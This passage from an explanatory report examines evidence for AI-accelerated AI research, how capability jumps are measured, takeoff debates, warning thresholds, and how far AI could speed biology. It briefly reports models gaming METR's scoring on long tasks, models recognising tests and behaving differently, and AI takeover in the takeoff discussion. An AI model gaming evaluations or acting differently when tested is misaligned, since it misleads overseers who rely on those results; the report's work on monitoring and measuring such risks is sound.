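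The two accounts may not conflict. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives in building its successor, while others reserve the term for growth that speeds itself up or needs no humans. AI could do much of the work behind every new model without the models improving any faster than before, if the problems had become harder. Several releases close together are also weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can divide one generation of work into several products. The October account is better evidence because it rests on a measured index, but some of the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may have come later.

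### When a speed-up would sustain itself

Cotra points out that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The size of the speed-up so far isn't enough to show whether it will compound. A company could work twice as fast as before and then stay at that speed, as a factory does after installing better machines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates whether the feedback loop from better models to research output to algorithmic progress is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". It estimates each link separately, then combines them. The threshold corresponds to r = 1 in the simpler models, but it applies while people still do part of the work, when doubling AI's ability may raise research output by much less than 100%. For example, if the next doubling of ability needs 60%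 more research, the better AI has to raise research output by more than 60% for progress to accelerate.

To tell whether a company has crossed this threshold, someone has to measure how much each further improvement in AI adds to the pace. A company could already have sped up without crossing it.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They can imagine an acceleration that soon stops because data or chips run short, or because the AI gets better only at AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, relying on the same paper, judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

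The most important missing data would show how each company divides its research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Researchers need these figures to estimate the strength of the loop. In TasteVal's calculations, for example, the loop fails if experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The companies could look up their own figures, but none publishes them.

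OpenAI's figures suggest that chips are scarce. When it restricted work with its Astra model in August for security reasons, the chips assigned to that class of model in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other uses waiting. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing supply had grown too. Without figures for both over time, outsiders cannot separate the effect of AI agents from that of the extra chips.

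### Access and interest

The companies have the best access to these facts and a large financial stake in how people interpret them. Nolan (2026) points out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June figures as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors will pay more for a company whose AI helps build better AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". However, people still choose the research goals and check the results.

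Anthropic also has a reason to report a low number, because a doubling due to AI would cross a threshold in its safety policy. Its public report in August was more confident than the private version that the figure was below two. So some errors could be underestimates rather than exaggerations.

Figures are more reliable when a company counts them mechanically, as with lines of code, or when they make its product look worse, as with OpenAI's rate of human intervention. Results that depend on which cases a company chooses need more care. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, reported in a footnote, the models' suggestions were judged better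 only about 20% of the time. The first figure shows that Claude can often improve on a known mistake. A company deciding whether to let AI direct research would also need to know how often it would replace a good decision with a worse one.

Outside assessment reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking the estimate of a doubling. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR's staff saw it in full and found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

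## How a jump in capability is recognised

A capability jump is a gain in AI ability much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Recognising one requires a measure of ability that has risen steadily for some time, and few measures of AI have lasted long enough. Anthropic's models, for example, may be improving twice as fast as they used to, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the company has settled into a faster pace or made one large gain that it won't repeat.

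### Size in months of earlier progress

The size of a jump is how much sooner a score is reached than it would have been at the old rate of progress. Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 2 points a month and stands at 40. Three months later a new model scores 64, instead of the 46 expected from the trend. At the old rate, the 24-point gain would have taken a year, so the model came nine months early. If models usually land within a month or two of the trend, nine months is a clear jump.

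The size of a jump depends on the curve the observer draws through the earlier results. Suppose a quantity has been 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and is then 32. Someone who thinks it doubles every year expected 16 and sees one extra year of progress. Someone who extends the straight line through the last two values expected 12 and sees five extra years. A short or noisy record is often consistent with both curves.

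A jump also differs from a change of pace, in which new results pull further and further ahead of the old trend. After a jump, progress returns to the old rate from a higher level. The first few results can look the same in both cases. METR argued that a single jump could not explain the recent rise in Anthropic's internal scores. The pseudonymous commentator dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Anthropic's first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. This would make the lasting speed-up smaller than METR's doubling. The graph has too few models to show which explanation is right.

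### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts studied older technologies to estimate how surprising a jump in AI would be. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. The group collected suggestions of inventions that might have been sudden, found historical data on a relevant measure, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new result came. It called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that, in its judgment, no plausible continuation would have reached the new result.

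*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor found in 1987. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to improve from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

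Some of the ten are less secure than others. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

Many famous inventions are missing from the list, because an invention can change the world without producing a jump on any obvious measure. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the present era of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

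Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. The chance of such a jump was about 0.1% a year for any one trend, or 1.4% for each new data point. These base rates are hard to apply to AI because they can give very different answers. If companies set ten new records a year on some AI measure, the yearly rate gives a 0.1% chance of a large jump that year, while the rate per data point gives about 13%. AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. But these rates are for jumps worth a century of progress, and in AI a jump worth two or three years would already matter a great deal.

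Grace also observed that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of faster progress rather than an isolated event.

Some jumps were also foreseeable. For years, aeroplanes gained speed faster than ships, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes separately could have predicted a jump. AI research may progress in a similar way. Models already design experiments about as well as leading experts, but they are poor at choosing problems. Better experiment design helps only to a limited extent while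 people have to choose the problems, and it might help much more soon after models can choose them well.

### The dispute over takeoff

AI researchers have argued for years over whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would be gradual or sudden. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that because many developers are trying to build AI that can improve AI, someone will build a system that is moderately good at it before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. The weaker system would already be changing the economy, so he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

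Yudkowsky expected much less warning. In exchanges with Christiano in 2021, he argued that important abilities can appear quickly once a design crosses some threshold, and that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from transforming the economy first. A system capable of taking over the world might then arrive while the economy was still growing at an ordinary rate. His favourite precedent was human evolution, in which a fairly modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that could build spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution never selected apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. AI companies, however, work on making their systems useful at every stage, so he expected AI to improve more gradually.

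Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events for which their views implied different odds. One they found was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it mainly suggests that both expected slower progress.

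Each has since been partly right. AI ability has grown through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, much as Christiano expected. But the economy has barely sped up. If superintelligence arrived by 2028 and soon made world output double in a year, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, and Christiano's prediction would be wrong. Someone who expects superintelligence that soon is predicting a sudden takeoff by his definition, even if every benchmark rises smoothly until then.

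### Scores that make smooth progress look sudden

Some apparent jumps come from the way people score a test. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This alarmed some people because dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

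Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and has the same chance of getting each digit right:

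| Each digit correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises gradually. In the right column, the model seems to have no ability and then acquires it quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the sudden gains became gradual. They also scored image-recognition models more harshly, which made the models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

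They did not show that real jumps are impossible, and all-or-nothing scores are often the right ones, since a proof with even one false step is invalid. But partial scores can help people see a jump coming. Someone who saw accuracy per digit rise from 60% to 80% could have predicted what would come next, but would have noticed little from complete answers alone.

### The length of tasks AI can do

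METR's time horizon is the best-known trend in AI ability, and Tadepalli's model relies on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, with 170 tasks in software and research and 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on every task several times and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time:

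P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly the AI's success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the AI has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and k is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

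In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* gives doubling times of 188 and 129 days from a later fit.

Researchers can use a doubling time to convert any new result into months of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. At one doubling every 131 days, the trend predicted about 7.5 hours, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of it. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to anything from two months behind the trend to more than a year ahead. The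 interval was this wide because Opus 4.6 had succeeded at so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to show where it would fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had gamed the scoring. New tasks are expensive, since timing three people on a two-week task takes six weeks of skilled work, and some of the three may fail.

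The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend, but an error that grew with task length would. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule that out, because METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks.

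Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI systems as tasks that take 2 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement. At 131 days per doubling, each increase would count as about 14 months of progress, so the first could easily look like a jump in capability even if the model had improved only slightly.

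In November METR published new measurements using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is somewhat faster than doubling every 131 days, but it is not a sudden break. METR also added tasks that require judgment, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful.

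Critics doubt that these horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with the lengths of task that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR wouldn't find a large gap surprising, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and it thinks of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee who doesn't know the project. Horizons also differ widely between fields, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. So a jump on METR's tasks need not mean a jump in research at an AI company. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations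 predict. A fixed difference between tidy and messy tasks explains this slower growth less easily than it explains the gap in length.

### Combining many tests into one index

Most tests are useful only briefly, because every model fails them at first and, a year or two later, every leading model passes. Epoch AI links many of them together in its Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability C, gives each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores:

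score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Models can be compared without all taking the same tests. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links their results. This gives a trend that covers a much longer period than any one test stays useful. Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep internal indices for the same purpose.

Epoch fixed the scale by setting GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra came out in September 2026, so the best score had risen 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. At that pace, Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about three months of progress, which is too little to count as a jump.

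An index can hide a jump in one field by averaging it with slower progress elsewhere. Lee's separate scores put Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The index also doesn't measure how useful each extra point is. A five-point gain might produce a slightly better chatbot at one level and an independent researcher at another.

### Testing three apparent jumps

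FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Odds are a fairer measure of this change than percentages, which squeeze progress together near 0 and 100. The odds of solving a problem rose from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, an increase of about 770-fold in 14 months, or 1.6-fold a month. If the odds had grown steadily at that rate, the score would have been 18% after three months, 48% after six and 79% after nine, which would have looked like a surge even though progress was steady.

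The real path also had several steps. In January 2026 Epoch recorded 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. That implies the odds grew about 1.4-fold a month before then and 1.8-fold a month afterwards, so progress accelerated somewhat, although Epoch revised the test in between. Tier 4 has no results from before July 2025, so there is no older trend to compare with. The evidence suggests very fast progress over many months rather than a single leap.

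Results on a simulated computer network changed much more abruptly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten the institute's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run. The two models are about three months of progress apart on Epoch's index. A run passes only if the AI completes the whole task, so, as in the ten-digit problem, a steady gain in reliability at each stage may have produced a sudden change in the pass rate. The older model's pass rate of zero doesn't show how close it came. But anyone defending a real network needs to know whether an AI can complete the whole task, and that ability changed suddenly, whatever the cause.

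The best candidate for a real jump is in how much a model can work out without writing down any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this as a time horizon and puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra is about three years ahead of their trend. Even 8 minutes, the lowest figure they consider likely, would be more than a year early. Because they published the forecast first, they couldn't have chosen the trend to make the result look dramatic. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute independently arrived at 30 minutes for mathematics. This jump, if it is one, left the broad index only slightly above its earlier level.

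### Warning signs chosen in advance

Companies can also decide beforehand which signs would count as a warning. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at either an AI that works as a superhuman research scientist, or AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

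Thresholds based on the pace of progress are slow to detect a sudden change. Waiting for several months of faster progress avoids false alarms from a single good model. But if progress is five times faster, a three-month wait allows as much progress as 15 months did before. A doubling of the pace is also hard to distinguish from noise, as METR found at Anthropic.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies to track. Five come from experiments, such as tests on AI research tasks and the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance. Two come from staff surveys, and seven from a company's own records, including how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing between uses, what share of research spending goes on computing, and which actions AI may take without human approval. The paper recommends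 reading the indicators together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

Whether these indicators would catch a sudden change depends on how it began. If a company gradually handed its research over to AI, it could quickly see in its own records that more computing was going to running AI researchers and that its staff were spending their time differently. If a single training run produced a far better AI researcher, those records would not change until the company put the new model to work. By then the acceleration might have started, and reviews of defects would come even later.

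In that case the only early warning would come from testing the model before the company used it for research. Such tests have to be hard enough that current models fail most of them, and they soon become too easy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR's task of designing useful AI evaluations is still hard enough, since every model has failed it. But it would need to award marks for partial success to give warning, because complete failures don't show whether models are getting closer to passing.

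Someone also has to act on the warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on productivity and human oversight but doesn't say what values would trigger limits. Governments may not receive such figures at all. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. *Comprehension Audits* also cites a proposal for a mandatory delay before a company may use any new model for AI research. Testers would get the same amount of time with every model, so the proposal doesn't depend on anyone recognising a jump early enough.

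## How far AI could speed up biology in principle

Better AI would lengthen lives only if it also sped up biological research. The best-known estimate of the speedup is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where Amodei predicted a "compressed 21st century" in which AI could fit the progress human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10.

The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei expects it to do nearly everything a biologist does, directing people's work as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Many biologists instead think of AI as a tool for analysing their data, which he considers the most common misunderstanding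 of his view.

### The argument for a compressed century

The argument has five steps:

1. A few discoveries drive most progress. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. Examples are genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. These discoveries depend on rare skill. The same few people often make several of them, and often in small projects that others thought unpromising.
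3. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
4. Most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.
5. With far more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

The second and third steps rest on examples rather than a systematic count, and the examples have other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and better students, which would help her make another even if the first was luck. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA now called CRISPR in 1987 but didn't know what they were for. In 2005 several groups matched the DNA between the repeats to viruses, which they could do only because other people had sequenced enough viruses by then. CRISPR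 gene editing followed in 2012. Part of those 25 years was spent waiting for data, and more talent would not have removed all of that wait.

Under the first step, up to half of progress could still come from work other than developing tools. If tools supply half of progress and are developed ten times as fast, while everything else continues at the old pace, total progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times as fast. A century of progress would then take about 18 years. Amodei expects the rest to speed up too, because he thinks most other advances follow from the tools.

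### Why not a century in a year

Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, however intelligent the experimenter is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some shortcuts, and the laws of physics rule out others. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

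Because of these limits, he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one. Some experiments have to follow others, and a single year leaves almost no time to repeat an animal study that went wrong. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if each project has a minimum duration. Suppose every project needs four year-long rounds of experiments. No project would finish in the first year, however many were started, but thousands run in parallel could finish at the end of the fourth.

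### One treatment and many treatments

The time to develop a single treatment depends mostly on its slowest stages. If a stage takes up a share p of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for testing. If AI makes discovery instant, the whole programme still takes seven years, which is 1.43 times as fast. If AI makes discovery only ten times as fast, the programme takes 7.3 years, which is 1.37 times as fast, so most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

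The number of new treatments can grow much more than this, because many programmes can run at the same time. Suppose 50 new treatments finish testing each year. If AI lets researchers start ten times as many equally good programmes, 500 will finish each year once the first of them complete seven years of testing, though each will have taken nearly as long as before.

Research on cancer, malaria and Alzheimer's disease can proceed in parallel, which is a good argument for the compressed century. But this requires ten times as many trials, with the patients, clinics and staff to run them. Better candidate treatments would reduce that burden. If AI raised the share of candidates that succeed from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many treatments.

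Parallel work helps least when each round of research depends on the result of the last and that result is slow to arrive. Ageing research is the extreme case. A doctor can see within days whether an antibiotic works, but researchers who give 50-year-olds a drug to slow ageing might wait 30 years to learn whether the drug extends life. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand drugs in that time, but none could use the final results to design a better drug until the trials ended, and three such rounds would take 90 years.

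Trials in 80-year-olds would produce results sooner, but they could miss a drug that works only if people start taking it in middle age. Amodei accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without being able to tell that they had. Some people might benefit from a drug before anyone has proved that it works, but they could not reliably tell it from a useless or harmful one. Amodei therefore considers biomarkers of ageing very important, because they could shorten the wait if they predict how long people will live.

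### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose model of research underlies the estimates of r, has extended the point about slow stages to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of essential tasks in which the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit the total. If machines become infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

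(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total cost that went to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as in Tadepalli's model. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

If AI became infinitely productive at all the work people can do from a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3. It would rise by half with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. When σ is exactly 0.5, the formula is 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same as for an instant stage, except that s is a share of cost instead of a share of time.

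This calculation assumes that the freed workers stay idle. In practice, a biologist who no longer had to analyse data could run more experiments, and AI could improve the experiments. Jones and Tonetti allow for such changes in a second model, in which new ideas and automation each increase the other. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at a constant rate of growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

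Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the dispute over AI and growth to disagreement about how much weak links limit growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation much sooner than Jones does, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument matters for biology too, but σ could be quite different for a laboratory than for an economy. For a laboratory, it depends on how often a biologist can replace an experiment with more thought.

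### Missing data and slow experiments

McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to Amodei, that many of the obstacles in biology are physical rather than computational. For example, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene without trying it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet the function of hundreds of its genes is still unknown. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

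Measurements of cells are also incomplete. A common method of reading which genes are active in single cells captures only 5% to 20% of a cell's RNA, according to Huxiu's *计算生物学大咖Aviv Regev* (2026). Most methods measure a cell at one moment and don't record how it changes. The trade magazine GEN reports that independent experiments often find different effects for the same genetic change. An AI trained on such data could end up predicting the quirks of particular laboratories.

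Developers could train language models on billions of pages that people had already written, and users can tell at once whether an answer is any good. Sceptics point out that no comparable record exists of what happens inside human bodies as they age. Privacy laws would make one hard to collect, and a drug's effects may take decades to appear.

People often cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as proof that AI can transform biology. It also depended on a large stock of data. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the program, explains in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that it learned from about 150,000 known structures. Biologists had spent 30 to 40 years working them out, and he thinks they were only just enough.

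Amodei answers that AI would collect the missing data itself. This meets the objection in principle, since an AI could order the experiments it needs, but the experiments take time. McCarty notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. The remaining dispute is over whether AI can avoid some experiments, run others faster, or learn more from each one.

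### Simulated cells

An accurate simulation of a cell would let researchers run many experiments at the speed of software. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that Hassabis believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it "1,000 times more efficient". That figure is a hope for one stage of the work rather than a measured result. In the ten-year example, making discovery a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster would save less than four additional months. The larger benefit would come from lower costs, which would let researchers consider many more candidates.

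Hassabis says there is still a long way to go. AlphaFold 3, the latest version he discusses, predicts how molecules interact in pairs, while a cell has cascades of interactions among many molecules. He suggests modelling a single pathway next, and then perhaps a yeast cell. He would reserve laboratory work for checking the computer's results.

Scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, turn down one gene at a time in living cells and record how the activity of the other genes changes. The institute runs a public contest to see how well people can predict these changes. In 2025, contestants worked on one type of cell and had some example results from it. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, in which contestants see the new cells only in their undisturbed state. This is closer to what biologists need, because many rare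 or diseased cells are hard to experiment on.

The results of the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge came out in November. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the final test covered 300 genes in three unfamiliar human cell lines. The top five teams all started from experiments that had turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the results, rather than relying on simulation alone. Such data already existed for at least 298 of the 300 genes.

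Even with this help, the leading models made two systematic errors in the practice round. They overestimated how similarly different cells would respond to the same change, predicting a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 when the measured value was 0.55. They also predicted far too many effects. Turning down a gene typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 others, but the winning model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said the models so far add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

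Data seem to have mattered more than model size. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of such experiments. Two independent researchers came second by cleaning and combining 222 datasets from 128 published studies. They beat a company whose model was trained on more than 37 million cells.

Companies describe their products more boldly. In September, *UAE hails AI cell model capable of simulating responses to drugs* (Combs, 2026) reported the launch of AIDO Cell, which its developer, GenBio AI, presents as a general-purpose simulator for cell biology. Arc's results are a good reason to wait for independent tests on unfamiliar cells before accepting that description. Even a perfect score in Arc's contest would cover only gene activity. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* points out that a cell also has a shape, a history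 and a position among other cells. Predicting how a whole person ages would require modelling all of this for trillions of cells over decades.

A mediocre simulation can still save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible drugs work, and a simulation picks out 100 that include 8 of the 10. The laboratory still has to run experiments, but on a tenth as many drugs, and it misses only two that work.

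### Automated laboratories

Robots could run the remaining experiments faster. A robot can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a technician, and can handle many samples at once. It can't make human cells divide sooner, but biologists can sometimes choose faster-growing organisms. McCarty mentions a marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for *E. coli*. Using it could help cut a day or two from the routine work of copying DNA.

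Amodei's AI could also direct human technicians, but there aren't enough of them. The United States has somewhat more than 500,000 researchers in the life sciences, or about one for every two AI scientists if there were a million of them. A large speed-up would therefore need many robots. It would also need cheaper materials. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 building blocks costs about $300, so the DNA alone for testing a million designs would cost $300 million.

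Diagnosing unexpected faults is harder to automate than carrying out routine steps. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory had a project that kept failing for six months before his team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an oily film on the liquid, so Rodriques expected people to stay closely involved. AI has improved greatly since he wrote that, and the agents in the shadow evaluations repaired faulty computers with hardly any help. But computers log their own errors, whereas a laboratory robot needs a suitable sensor to detect an oily film.

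### Larger effects and faster approval

Trials take up much of the time in drug development, and Amodei blames most of their slowness on drugs that barely work. An average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a large trial to distinguish its effect from chance. Suppose 20% of patients die within a year without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a drug cuts that share to 18% takes about 6,000 people in each group, while showing a cut to 10% takes about 200.

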